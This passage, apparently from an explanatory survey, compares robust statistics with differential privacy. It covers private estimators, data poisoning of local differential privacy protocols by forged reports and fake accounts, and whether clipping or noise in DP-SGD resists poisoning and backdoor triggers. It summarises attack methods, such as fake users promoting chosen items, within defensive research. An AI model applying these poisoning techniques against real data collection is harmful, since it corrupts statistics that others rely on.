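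This proof doesn't use robustness, so the mechanism is private for any estimator, but it is accurate only for a robust one. Suppose the firm used the mean without clipping and rounded it to the nearest thousand. One extreme salary can move the mean anywhere, so every wrong answer has a score of 1. The correct answer then has a 1.6 per cent chance of being published, and collecting more salaries does not raise that chance.

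### From robust accuracy to private accuracy

*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) proves that robust estimators in general can be turned into private ones. Asi and colleagues proved this independently. Both proofs are "black-box" reductions, meaning they use only the estimator's accuracy under corruption, not how it works inside. Earlier private methods also borrowed from robust statistics, but each needed its own analysis.

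For answers that can be any real number, or a list of D real numbers, the mechanism needs a small change, because otherwise only a single point would have a score of 0. Each candidate gets the lowest score found within a chosen distance of it. Let α(η) be the robust estimator's error when a fraction η of the records is corrupt, and let α(η₀) be that distance. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the published answer is within 2α(η₀) of the truth, except with a probability of 2β, if

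n ≥ [D · log(2α(η)/α(η₀)) + log(1/β)] / (ηε) for every η from η₀ to 1

apart from a small logarithmic term. (They leave out the division by 2 in the exponent, so their mechanism is 2ε-differentially private.)

The proof compares the number of bad answers with their low probability, as in the table of salaries. If a candidate has a score of ηn, changing ηn data points can make the estimator return a value within α(η₀) of it. Because the estimator is robust, that value is also within α(η) of the truth. The candidate is therefore within α(η₀) + α(η) of the truth, which is at most 2α(η), so all candidates with this score fit in a ball of radius 2α(η). The candidates with a score of 0 fill a ball of radius α(η₀). The volume of a ball in D dimensions grows with the D-th power of its radius, so the bad candidates occupy at most (2α(η)/α(η₀))^D times as much space as the good ones, but each is less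 likely by a factor of e^(−εηn). The condition on n makes the second factor small enough to outweigh the first at every score, and summing over the scores completes the proof.

The dimension D matters a great deal here. At η = η₀ the larger ball has twice the radius of the smaller one, so in ten dimensions it has 1,024 times the volume. At ε = 1 the exponential factor offsets this difference in volume after 7 changed records. In 1,000 dimensions, offsetting the difference takes 693 changed records.

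Hopkins and colleagues apply the result to the mean of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in d dimensions, where each measurement has a variance of 1 and the measurements are uncorrelated. The analyst knows in advance that the mean is within a distance R of zero and wants an error of at most α. A good robust estimator has an error of about α + η when fewer than half of the records are corrupt. Beyond that, the only limit on its error is R. Putting this into the lemma gives, up to constant factors,

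n ≈ d/α² + (d + log(1/β))/(αε) + (d · log R)/ε

The first term, d/α², is the number of records needed without privacy. The middle term comes from small corrupted fractions, with η close to α, and the last from η = 1, where the whole dataset is corrupt. With d = 100, α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the first term is 10,000. At ε = 1 the other two are about 1,000 and 700, if β isn't tiny, so privacy requires about 17% more records. At ε = 0.1 they are about 10,000 and 7,000, and the analyst needs nearly three times as many records as without privacy. No ε-differentially private method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

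The lemma sometimes requires far more data than necessary. Suppose the analyst wants each of the d coordinates of the mean to be accurate to within α, instead of limiting the total distance. The lemma's privacy term is again d/(αε). But an attacker who controls a fraction η of the records can move the mean by a total distance of only about η, and so can't shift every coordinate by η at once. The lemma's bound counts a cube of bad answers, most of which no attacker could cause. By counting more carefully, Hopkins and colleagues reduce this term to about d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε). With d = 10,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the term falls from 100,000 to under 6,000, although both bounds also contain the term (d · log R)/ε. The better bound requires knowledge of how the estimator behaves, so it is no longer black-box.

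### How close the two kinds of error are

Asi and colleagues state their version in terms of a corrupted fraction τ. If a robust estimator has an error of at most α, except with probability β, when the corrupted fraction is

τ = 2 · [d · log(R/α₀ + 1) + log(1/β)] / (nε)

then the private version has an error of at most 4α, except with probability 2β. The tolerance α₀ can be any number up to α. Take n = 10,000, ε = 1, β = 0.01 and R/α₀ = 1,000. In one dimension the estimator has to withstand about 23 corrupt records, or 0.23 per cent of the data. In 100 dimensions it has to withstand about 1,390, or 14 per cent.

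Group privacy gives a bound in the other direction. Asi and colleagues combine the two bounds for one-dimensional problems, such as estimating a single average or median. They compare the smallest error that any private method can guarantee with the smallest error that any robust method can guarantee. The best private error at a given ε equals, up to a constant factor, the best robust error at a corrupted fraction of about

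τ ≈ log(n)/(nε)

With 10,000 records, this is about 9 corrupt records at ε = 1 and about 90 at ε = 0.1, again up to a constant. So the lowest error anyone can achieve when estimating an average with 9 corrupt records in 10,000 is roughly the lowest error anyone can achieve when estimating it privately at ε = 1. The theorem allows the two methods somewhat different failure probabilities, both shrinking as a power of 1/n. It also assumes that the error without corruption or privacy doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/n, which is true of most ordinary problems.

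This equivalence holds when the corrupted fraction is very small. Robust statisticians usually want to tolerate a fixed share of bad data, such as 5 per cent, which is much more than 9 records in 10,000. Estimating one number privately is therefore about as hard as estimating it while tolerating a small amount of corruption.

In d dimensions, the two errors can differ by a factor of about d, and for the Gaussian mean they do. A corrupted fraction τ adds an error of about τ to a good robust estimate in any number of dimensions. Privacy adds an error of about d/(nε), and the lower bounds show that no private method can avoid this. The errors differ because a private method has to add randomness in every direction, while an attacker with a few records can push the estimate in only one direction at a time.

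Even so, the conversion often gives the best possible private method for high-dimensional problems. Asi and colleagues used it to obtain what they believe are the first optimal methods with δ = 0 for linear regression on Gaussian data and for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

### Unlimited ranges and unusual datasets

With δ = 0, every private method needs a finite range R. Suppose a private method could find the right answer at least half the time for means arbitrarily far apart. Any dataset can be turned into any other with at most n replacements, so by group privacy, the method run on one fixed dataset must return an answer close to each of the other right ones with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. If there are more than 2e^(εn) distinguishable answers, these probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. In d dimensions the number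 of distinguishable answers grows like R^d, so n must be at least about (d · log R)/ε, which is the last term in the formula for the Gaussian mean.

With δ above zero, the mechanism can exclude every answer whose score exceeds some limit K, so the range no longer matters. But an answer just inside the limit for one dataset may be just outside it for a neighbouring one, and its probability would drop to zero. This doesn't violate privacy if the answers that drop out had a total probability below δ, as they will for well-behaved data, where few answers have a score near K. But privacy has to hold for every dataset, including unusual ones where changing a single record might push a huge region of answers across the limit.

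Asi and colleagues return to propose-test-release to deal with this. Their program first counts how many records separate the data from the nearest dataset on which K + 1 changes could move the estimator by more than a set bound. It adds noise to this count and continues only if the result is large enough. Well-behaved data almost always pass. If δ is no larger than β, and the estimator's error is at most α when a fraction 8(d + log(1/δ))/(nε) of the data is corrupted, the published answer is within 7α of the truth. For one dimension, n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the fraction is about 1.2 per cent, or nearly 120 records. This is several times the 23 records for δ = 0, but this version works for an unlimited range.

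Hopkins and colleagues instead place a stronger requirement on the estimator, a kind of worst-case robustness. On any dataset, it may either return an estimate or report failure. If it returns an estimate, then after further corruption of up to a fixed fraction of the data, it must either report failure or return an estimate close to the first. Ordinary robust estimators of means, covariances and regression lines meet this requirement after simple adjustments.

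### Fast private methods

The main practical limitation of both reductions is running time. For the median, a program can find a score just by counting the salaries between t and the middle. For most estimators in many dimensions, nobody knows how to find the score without searching an impractically large number of altered datasets, and the program must also draw a random point according to those scores. The basic reduction therefore shows that an accurate private method exists without providing one that is practical for large problems.

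Some fast methods use a technique called sum-of-squares. A robust estimator might search for a clean dataset that agrees with most of the given records and has the properties expected of clean data, but that search is hard. Sum-of-squares looks for something weaker, a set of numbers that pass the same simple polynomial tests as averages over many possible clean datasets. Such sets of numbers form a convex region, and a computer can find the best point in a convex region in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

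Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, built a private method on this technique before the general reductions appeared. They wanted to estimate covariance, which describes how much measurements vary and how they vary together. This was difficult because robust estimators can be unstable under small changes to the data. Suppose the data are a perfect sample from a Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the estimator looks for a clean dataset that agrees with all but a fraction η of them. Some datasets with a variance slightly above 1 qualify, and so do some with a variance slightly below 1. Replacing one record might make the estimator switch from one to the other, which can change the answer by an amount proportional to η even if there are a million records.

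Kothari and colleagues used a program that gives each record a weight. Among all acceptable solutions, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which makes the choice unique and spreads the weight as evenly as possible. It also picks the assumed fraction of outliers at random, favouring values around which the solution hardly changes. With both steps, replacing one of n records changes the weights by a total of only about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million records.

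Kothari and colleagues also needed a new kind of noise. If one measurement has a variance of a million and another has a variance of 0.01, noise large enough to hide a change in the first will overwhelm the second, so they scale the noise in each direction to the estimated variance in that direction. Noise that depends on the data usually leaks information, as the example with nine employees showed. Here it leaks very little, because the covariance estimates from neighbouring datasets are so similar that the two noise distributions are almost the same.

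Kothari and colleagues' method was the first to estimate covariance privately in polynomial time without assuming that the variances are on similar scales, and it tolerates a constant fraction of outliers. But it needs a number of records proportional to d⁸. It is also not fully black-box, because the robust estimator has to work by assigning weights to records, and they had to check the details for each estimator.

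Hopkins and colleagues reduced the number of records needed to about d² by using a sum-of-squares program to compute an approximate score for the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. The shape of these scores lets a program sample from them in polynomial time. The resulting methods estimate the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, with δ = 0 or δ above zero, and are robust to a nearly optimal fraction of bad records. The best earlier method that was fast, private and optimally robust needed about d^3.5 records. For ten measurements per person, ignoring other factors, d² is 100, d^3.5 is about 3,200 and d⁸ is 100 million. Some earlier private methods also needed only roughly d² records, depending on the accuracy and δ, but lacked this robustness.

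The fast method for the mean assumes that the clean data vary equally in all directions. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an equally fast method without this assumption, and with the same tiny failure probability, would also improve on the best fast robust estimators, which researchers have seriously tried to improve without success. Nobody has a reduction that turns every fast robust estimator into a fast private one, and Asi and colleagues list this as an open problem.

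### Estimation with prior knowledge

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the conversion to Bayesian estimation, where the analyst starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, for the unknown quantity. For a Gaussian mean with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and equal variance in all directions, the best estimate without privacy is the sample average shrunk towards zero. A private method should come as close as possible to that estimate.

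For this, Chen and colleagues need a robust estimator that recovers the average of the original clean sample after someone has corrupted part of it. Ordinary robust estimators instead try to find the population mean, which differs from the sample average by about √(d/n). That difference is as large as the whole error of the best Bayesian estimate, so an estimator that ignored it would be too inaccurate. Although the sample average is the standard example of a fragile statistic, it can be recovered here because the clean records are Gaussian, so no small group of them can have shifted their average very far.

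They give two ways to do this. The slow method searches through all datasets that differ from the given one in at most a fraction η of the records, and looks for one in which every small group of records has an average close to the overall average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error is about η + √η · (d/n)^(1/2). The fast method uses a sum-of-squares program to look for a large subset of the records whose covariance is limited. Its error is about η + √η · (d/n)^(1/4).

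The reduction then turns these into private methods, and setting η to d/(nε) gives their error. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, this fraction is 1 per cent. The slow method then adds an error of about 0.02 and the fast one about 0.04, up to constants, both less than the error of about 0.1 from sampling alone. Privacy adds even less error if the prior is precise in some directions, because the method relies little on the data there and can add less noise.

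Chen and colleagues obtained similar results for linear regression, but they had to develop a new sum-of-squares program. It needs a number of records proportional to d, rather than d² as in earlier programs of this kind, but it assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

Chen and colleagues' hardness result suggests that no fast method can close the gap between 0.04 and 0.02, but it is tight only for methods that fail with probability as small as about e^(−d). A fast method that fails 1 per cent of the time might still do better. They also leave open how well a fast method can do when δ is above zero, where their argument doesn't apply.

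## When does a method have one property and lack the other?

Converting a robust method into a private one takes extra data and noise because the definitions of robustness and privacy differ in which datasets they cover, what must stay the same when the data change, which records they protect, and how many records may change at once. Each difference allows a method to have one property without the other.

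### Robust methods that expose people

Privacy has to hold on every dataset, but robustness only has to hold near well-behaved data. The median can therefore count as robust even though changing one record in the dataset 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 can move it from 0 to 100. Such datasets can occur in practice, for example when 1,001 people vote on a proposal, with 0 for no and 100 for yes. The median then shows which side won. If 501 vote no and 500 vote yes, any no voter could flip the published median by switching, and anyone who knows how the other 1,000 voted can work out that person's vote from the median.

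Robustness limits how far an answer moves, while privacy limits how much the probability of each answer changes. Suppose the salaries of a firm's 5,001 employees lie so close together that 50 false entries could move the median by at most 20. The median is very robust, but publishing it without noise would reveal one employee's exact salary.

A method with no randomness cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its data. Suppose such a method gives different outputs on two neighbouring datasets. The first output has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other, so differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 1. To be private, the method must therefore give the same output on any two neighbouring datasets. It then gives the same output on all datasets, because changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other.

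This is why a stable learner, such as regularised regression, is not private without added noise. As with the exact clipped mean, an attacker who knows all the other records can work out the missing one. Here, the attacker trains the model once with each candidate record and checks which ones give exactly the published parameters.

As Kothari and colleagues point out, privacy has to protect ordinary records as well as outliers. In the earlier example of five salaries, in thousands, the false entry of 1,000 left the median at 35. But if the middle earner's salary rises from 35 to 36, the median also rises to 36. The median therefore reveals an ordinary earner's exact salary, even though it hides the outlier. It is still robust, because 36 describes a typical salary as well as 35 does.

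### Private methods that a poisoner can move

Privacy guarantees usually cover a few records, while robust statistics is meant to tolerate a fixed share of bad data. Suppose a firm clips 1,000 salaries to the range from 0 to 100,000 and publishes their mean with Laplace noise at ε = 1. One record can move the mean by at most 100, and the noise has a scale of 100, so the published mean is private. But 100 poisoned records can move it by up to 10,000, a hundred times the scale of the noise. Collecting more data doesn't help if the poisoned share stays the same. With 100,000 salaries, the noise scale falls to 1, but an attacker who controls a tenth of the records can still move the mean by up to 10,000.

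The median resists poisoning better than the mean on typical data. If the 1,000 salaries are spread evenly between 30 and 50 thousand, an attacker who changes each of the lowest 100 to 100 thousand raises the mean by about 7 thousand and the median by only 2 thousand.

The firm could try to use group privacy to cover 100 records by lowering ε to 0.01, so that 100 changes multiply the probability of any output by at most 2.7. The noise would then have a scale of 10, as large as the shift it is meant to guard against. Asi and colleagues note that researchers mostly study private estimators with 1/ε much smaller than the number of records, where the guarantee cannot cover a constant fraction of the data.

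A method that always publishes 35, regardless of the data, is perfectly private and impossible to poison. It is also useless, so a definition of robustness has to include accuracy. Asi and colleagues' definition compares the answer with the true value for the population rather than with the answer on clean data, so a constant satisfies it only if it happens to be right. Differential privacy has no such condition, so anyone who proposes a private method has to prove its accuracy separately. Experiments also need to check accuracy, because a model that has learned almost nothing will resist most attacks.

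### Randomising each person's report

In the examples so far, a trusted party collects the true records and adds noise to the result. Local differential privacy removes the need for trust because each person's device randomises their report before sending it. For any two values a person might hold, the probabilities of sending a given message differ by a factor of at most e^ε. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) lists several large deployments. Google used local differential privacy to collect the default home pages of Chrome users, Microsoft to gather usage statistics in Windows 10, and Apple to find popular emojis.

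The oldest method of this kind is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys. For a yes-or-no question, the device sends the true answer with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.1, p is 52.5 per cent, so a single report reveals very little. If Y of the n reports are yes, the collector estimates the number of people whose true answer is yes as

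[Y − (1 − p)n] / (2p − 1)

The subtraction removes the yes reports expected if everyone's true answer were no. The division scales up the small remainder. At ε = 0.1 the divisor is about 0.05, so every yes report adds 10.5 to the estimate and every no report subtracts 9.5. An honest person's contribution averages 0 if their true answer is no and 1 if it is yes.

Someone who lies about their answer but lets the device randomise it therefore adds 1 to the estimated number of yeses on average, while someone who bypasses the device and sends yes adds 10.5. In a survey of a million people, the randomisation gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If 1 per cent of respondents have a true answer of no and lie, they raise the estimate by 1 point, but if they forge their reports they raise it by 10.5 points. Even if nobody's true answer were yes, forgers making up 9.5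 per cent of the survey could raise the estimate to about 100 per cent.

With a trusted collector, a smaller ε means more noise but gives a poisoner no extra power. The collector could count the true answers and add Laplace noise with a scale of 10, which also gives ε = 0.1. A false record would then add only 1 to the count. In the local version, stronger privacy makes poisoning easier because the effect of a forged yes is e^ε/(e^ε − 1), which rises from 1.6 at ε = 1 to 10.5 at ε = 0.1 and 100.5 at ε = 0.01.

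This is consistent with the theorem that private methods resist poisoning. Group privacy still limits what liars can do, because they change only the data that go into the randomisation. The theorem doesn't cover forgers, who replace the randomisation's output.

### How far forgers can shift a result

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that the collector in a non-interactive protocol cannot undo the damage by treating the forged reports as contaminated data and applying robust statistics. In these protocols, people send their reports without any back-and-forth with the collector.

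The proof first shows that any ε-private way of randomising a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to using randomised response and then processing the result further, so an attack on randomised response works against every such protocol. The attacker picks m of the n people at random and makes them all send yes. The resulting messages look much like those from an honest population in which more people would say yes. For a million people, 10,000 of them controlled by the attacker, and ε = 0.1, the bound implies that no collector can reliably distinguish an evenly split population under attack from an honest one with about 62 per cent yes answers.

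The problem gets worse when there are many possible answers. Suppose the collector estimates how often people type each of d words, and measures error as the sum of the errors in all d frequencies. If m people lie, they can change the true frequencies by about m/n, but if they forge their messages, they can shift the estimate by about √d · m/(εn). With 10,000 words and ε = 1, forging is about a hundred times as damaging as lying, and about 1 per cent of the users can make the estimate meaningless.

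Cheu and colleagues worked out the damage for several tasks. These are the results for the best protocols, without constants and logarithmic factors:

| What the collector estimates | Error with honest users | Error that m forgers can add | Share of forgers that makes the estimate meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who answer yes | 1/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε |
| Frequencies of d items (sum of errors) | d/(ε√n) | √d · m/(εn) | ε/√d |
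| Frequencies of d items (largest error) | 1/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε |
| Average of gradients with d components | √d/(ε√n) | m/(εn) | ε |

In each row, the honest error shrinks as more people take part, but the damage from a fixed share of forgers does not.

Protocols that are equally accurate with honest users can differ greatly in how much damage a forger can do. In the simplest protocol for estimating item frequencies, each person sends one randomised bit for every item. A forger can falsify all d bits and do about √d times as much damage as under the best protocols, which reduce each report to a single bit. In one of these, the server gives each user a random list of plus and minus signs, one for each item. The user sends back a randomised version of the sign for their own item, so a forger can choose only between plus and minus.

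The range of possible messages matters for numerical data too. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to report a number between −1 and 1. Adding Laplace noise on the device protects privacy, but the noise has no upper limit, so a forger can send a billion without breaking the protocol's rules. Another method with the same ε sends only one of two values, about −20 or 20 at ε = 0.1.

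### Promoting chosen items

The forgers that Cheu and colleagues studied want to make the estimate as wrong as possible. Cao and colleagues studied attackers who want to make particular items look popular, such as a phishing page they hope to pass off as a common home page. These attackers create or buy fake accounts, and a phone-verified Google account cost only 3 to 50 US cents.

One of the protocols that Cao and colleagues attacked sends a randomised bit for every item. An honest device sends a 1 for its user's own item half the time, and a 1 for any other item with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). A fake user sends a 1 for every item the attacker wants to promote and adds some random 1s elsewhere so that the total number of 1s looks normal. At ε = 1, each forged 1 adds about 3.2 to an item's estimated count. A fake user who promotes ten items therefore adds about 32 in total, while an honest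 user adds 1 to a single item on average. If 5 per cent of users are fake, the estimated shares of the ten items rise by a combined 158 percentage points, which matches the gain of 1.58 that they report for ten items under this protocol.

They also attacked a protocol that identifies the most popular items. On all three of their datasets, making 5 per cent of the users fake was enough to get ten randomly chosen items into the top fifteen.

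Estimated shares that add up to far more than 100 per cent are obviously wrong. Cao and colleagues' simplest defence adjusts the estimates so that none is negative and they sum to 1, which reduced the gain from 1.58 to 0.46. Another detects groups of users whose reports all support the same set of items, which brought the gain close to zero. But the two defences together left a gain of 0.43 in a protocol where each user picks a rule that sorts the items into a few groups, called a hash function, and reports a randomised group. Fake users can look for a hash function that puts all the promoted items into one group.

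### Later defences

Some later defences are meant to correct the results after an attack. *LDPRecover* (2024) treats the observed frequencies as a mixture of genuine and malicious ones and estimates the genuine part without using details of the attack. In tests, it substantially reduced the gains of targeted attacks.

Others try to find the fake users. An attacker can evade Cao and colleagues' detector by having each fake user support only a random subset of the promoted items. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that also works against this trick. On a measure that is 1 when a detector flags every fake user and nobody else, it scored about 0.8 in most cases against the original attack, compared with 0.3 for the older detector.

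Li and colleagues then designed a stealthier attack, in which the number of 1s varies between fake reports as it does between honest ones. This made individual fake users difficult to identify, although a second test detected that an attack was under way in almost every setting they tried. Neither test can detect people who only lie about their data, because their reports follow the protocol exactly.

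Correcting the estimates after the reports are collected works worst when privacy is strongest (small ε). Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2025), in *Augmented Shuffle Protocols for Accurate and Robust Frequency Estimation under Differential Privacy*, tested both *LDPRecover* and the adjustment that makes the shares sum to 1, and found that they helped little when ε was small. This is unsurprising given Cheu and colleagues' theorem, because an attack can produce reports that look like those of a different honest population.

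Changing the protocol is more promising. Zhao and colleagues give each user a random list of signs, as in the protocols that Cheu and colleagues recommend, but their protocol handles users who hold several items at once. Each user's device adds up the user's values with those signs, clips the total to a narrow range and randomises it. Clipping normally biases the estimate, so designers tend to choose a wide range. Zhao and colleagues calculate the bias exactly and correct for it, so they can clip more tightly, which limits how much forgers can distort the estimate. They also prove that, with n users who each hold s of d items, q forgers using any attack add at most about q√(ds · log n)/(εn) to the total error. This limit is still proportional to 1/ε, so stronger privacy still allows more damage.

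Murakami and colleagues remove that dependence by having an intermediary, called a shuffler, add the noise instead of the users. Users encrypt their true values and send them to the shuffler, which cannot read them. The shuffler discards some of the messages at random, adds a random number of encrypted dummy values for each item, and mixes everything before sending it to the collector, which decrypts the messages and counts them. The dummies and the discarded messages act as noise on each count, so a fake user can lie about a value but can no longer skip the randomisation. Murakami and colleagues proved that the protocol's robustness to poisoning does not depend on ε. But users have to trust the shuffler and the collector not to work together.

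Cryptography can also force users to randomise honestly. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each user's device first commits to its data and its share of the random numbers, so it cannot change them later. It receives the server's share only after committing. Together, the two shares determine the only report that the device can prove valid, so it must send that report or nothing.

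An attacker can still exploit the option of sending nothing. Suppose that, under randomised response at ε = 0.1, an attacker's devices all commit to yes but stay silent whenever the prescribed report is no. About 52.5 per cent of them will send a yes, and each yes adds 10.5. If the server ignores missing reports, the attacker gains about 5.5 per device, which is less than a forger's 10.5 but far more than a liar's 1.

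### Robustness to altered inputs

In machine learning, "robustness" often means a trained model's resistance to small changes in its inputs, rather than resistance to poisoned training data. An attacker might make a model label a cat as a lorry by altering the photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual way of achieving this kind of robustness can increase the influence of single training points.

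In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six training methods designed to resist altered inputs, and all six made membership inference easier. One of them trains the model on images altered to fool it. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, this raised the accuracy of membership inference from 57 to 76 per cent, where guessing gives 50. These methods are meant to keep the model's prediction the same when any input changes slightly, but they can enforce this only around the training examples. The CIFAR10 model correctly classified 96 per cent of altered training images but only 47 per cent of altered test images, so an attacker could use the difference to recognise training data. Strobel and Shokri wrote in 2022 that the whole generation of such methods seemed to have this problem, but that it was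 unclear whether any method could avoid it.

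## In private training, is it the clipping or the noise that resists poison?

Differentially private training of neural networks usually uses DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and then adds noise. A privacy guarantee requires both steps, but resistance to poisoning might come mainly from one of them. If clipping provides most of the resistance, a developer concerned only about poisoning could leave out the noise and get a more accurate model.

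### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training, called stochastic gradient descent or SGD, takes a small batch of examples at a time and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The gradient of an example is a vector with one number for each parameter, and it gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. SGD averages the gradients in the batch and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, in the widely used version that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes how the average is computed:

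1. The program computes the gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
2. It replaces gᵢ with ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to each coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size B and moves the parameters θ against it, with a step size r:

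θ ← θ − r · [ḡ₁ + … + ḡ_B + noise] / B

Adding one example to the batch changes the average by at most C/B, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C/B.

With C = 1, B = 1,000 and σ = 1, one added example moves the average by at most 0.001. The noise has a standard deviation of σC/B in every coordinate, which is also 0.001. An observer who knew all the other gradients and looked only along the direction of the one in question would still guess correctly only 69 per cent of the time whether the example was in the batch. But fifty poisoned examples whose gradients all point the same way move the average by 0.05, or fifty standard deviations of the noise. Noise large enough to hide one example is too small to hide the group, as with output perturbation.

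This ratio is the same over 3,600 steps. With 60,000 training examples, each example takes part in about 60 of those steps, so its pushes add up to at most 0.06 (leaving out the step size). Random noise partly cancels itself, so its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √3,600, from 0.001 to 0.06. In the worst case, one example's total push still equals one standard deviation of the noise, and the total push of fifty examples equals fifty. The actual push is usually smaller, because an example's gradient usually shrinks once the model has learned it.

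In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector in each step has a length of about 1.0, twenty times the combined push of the fifty poisoned examples. But the noise is spread over a million directions, and only the part along the attacker's direction can counter the attack. That part is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them. The rest disturbs what the model learns from clean data.

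Clipping directly reduces how far poisoned examples move the average gradient. Suppose clean gradients have a length of 0.5 and poisoned ones a length of 20. Without clipping, fifty aligned poisoned examples would move the average by 1.0. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of C = 1 reduces that to 0.05 and leaves the clean gradients unchanged. This advantage depends on the poisoned gradients being longer than the clean ones.

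### Attacks with one poisoned example and with many

Poisoned gradients are often longer than clean ones. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the two during training in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. When they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress", the poisoned gradients were longer and pointed roughly the opposite way. When they planted a backdoor with a small white square, the difference was large at first but faded as the model learned the trigger.

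They then trained models with DP-SGD, or a variant based on the Adam optimiser, varying the clipping limit and the noise separately. The first attack randomly flipped labels in a dataset of coats and dresses. When the amount of poison equalled 40 per cent of the clean data, a logistic regression lost 2.8 per cent of its accuracy without a defence and 1.1 per cent with a clipping limit of C = 4. Adding noise to this clipping increased the accuracy loss.

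Neither clipping nor noise helped against a stronger indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. The undefended model lost 17.8 per cent of its accuracy, and with clipping at C = 2 it lost 21.7 per cent. The attack's 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of only three images, one of which, a coat, appeared 3,970 times. Identical examples have identical gradients, so this is an extreme case of the coordinated group. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would probably have found it.

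Clipping did best against an attack with a single poisoned example. The attacker picks a test example for the model to misclassify, then subtly alters an example from another class so that the network represents the two similarly. The altered example keeps its correct label, so someone checking the data sees nothing odd. The victim then retrains an existing model on data that include it. For a logistic regression on shopping records, clipping at C = 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 47 to 9 per cent, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a small neural network on pictures of clothes, clipping at C = 1 cut the success rate to 1.3 per cent.

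On CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures, clipping at C = 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate from 50 to 21 per cent, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 left the success rate at 21 per cent and reduced the accuracy loss to 15 per cent. So noise doesn't always make a clipped model less accurate, although Hong and colleagues don't explain why it helped here.

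Some of these defences offered no meaningful privacy. On the shopping records, training with C = 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01 held the attack's success rate to 9 per cent. With that multiplier, one example can contribute a hundred times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise hides almost nothing about it. Clipping alone provided most of the protection against the attack, even though it gave no privacy guarantee.

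When the attacker could use several poisoned examples against the same target, however, the attack on the shopping records succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time at every clipping limit. Tighter clipping only raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Hong and colleagues explain that a lone poisoned example appears in a batch at most once, while several can appear in the same batch, where clipping limits the influence of each but not their combined influence.

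Enough noise did stop this attack, but it also made the models much less accurate. For the logistic regression, a noise multiplier of 0.4 reduced the attack's success rate to 7 per cent and cut accuracy by three quarters. For a neural network, a multiplier of 1.0 reduced the success rate to zero and cut accuracy by 61 per cent. The noise stays the same size throughout training, while the clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so late in training the noise far outweighs them. Hong and colleagues suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass over the data, but they point out that this would give up the privacy guarantee.

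The protection can also carry over to later training. When Hong and colleagues trained a logistic regression with DP-SGD on clean data and then retrained it without DP-SGD on poisoned data, the single-example attack succeeded 17 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a model never trained privately. Using DP-SGD only for the retraining gave a similar 18 per cent. With several poisoned examples, the attack always succeeded against the model first trained privately, but it needed 3.5 of them on average instead of 1.8.

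### Private models compared with undefended ones

A year later, Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that clipping explains the success of DP-SGD and that differential privacy as such is not a defence. They proposed two measures. The first, vulnerability, compares a defended model with an undefended one:

V = (loss of the defended model after poisoning − loss of the undefended model on clean data) / (loss of the undefended model after poisoning − loss of the undefended model on clean data)

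The losses are measured on the target, the example the attacker wants the model to get wrong. V is 0 if the defence restores the loss of a clean, undefended model, and 1 if it has no effect. A value above 1 means the target's loss is higher than with no defence. The second measure, friendly fire, is the probability that the defence raises the loss on an example by more than a threshold T. It measures the harm a defence does to examples nobody attacked.

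Oprea and Jagielski attacked models trained on the threes and fives from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each target in the test set, they replaced five training examples with five mislabeled copies of the target. They trained private logistic regressions by objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the training objective and doesn't clip gradients. In a separate test, they trained models by gradient descent with clipping and no noise.

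| Training | Accuracy (undefended) | Accuracy (defended) | Median V | V for the middle half of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 91.4% | 27.3 | 10.4 to 88.0 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 100% | 94.9% | 16.5 | 9.1 to 57.8 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 100% | 97.2% | 9.2 | 7.1 to 41.9 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.7% | 95.3% | 0.94 | −0.57 to 3.5 |
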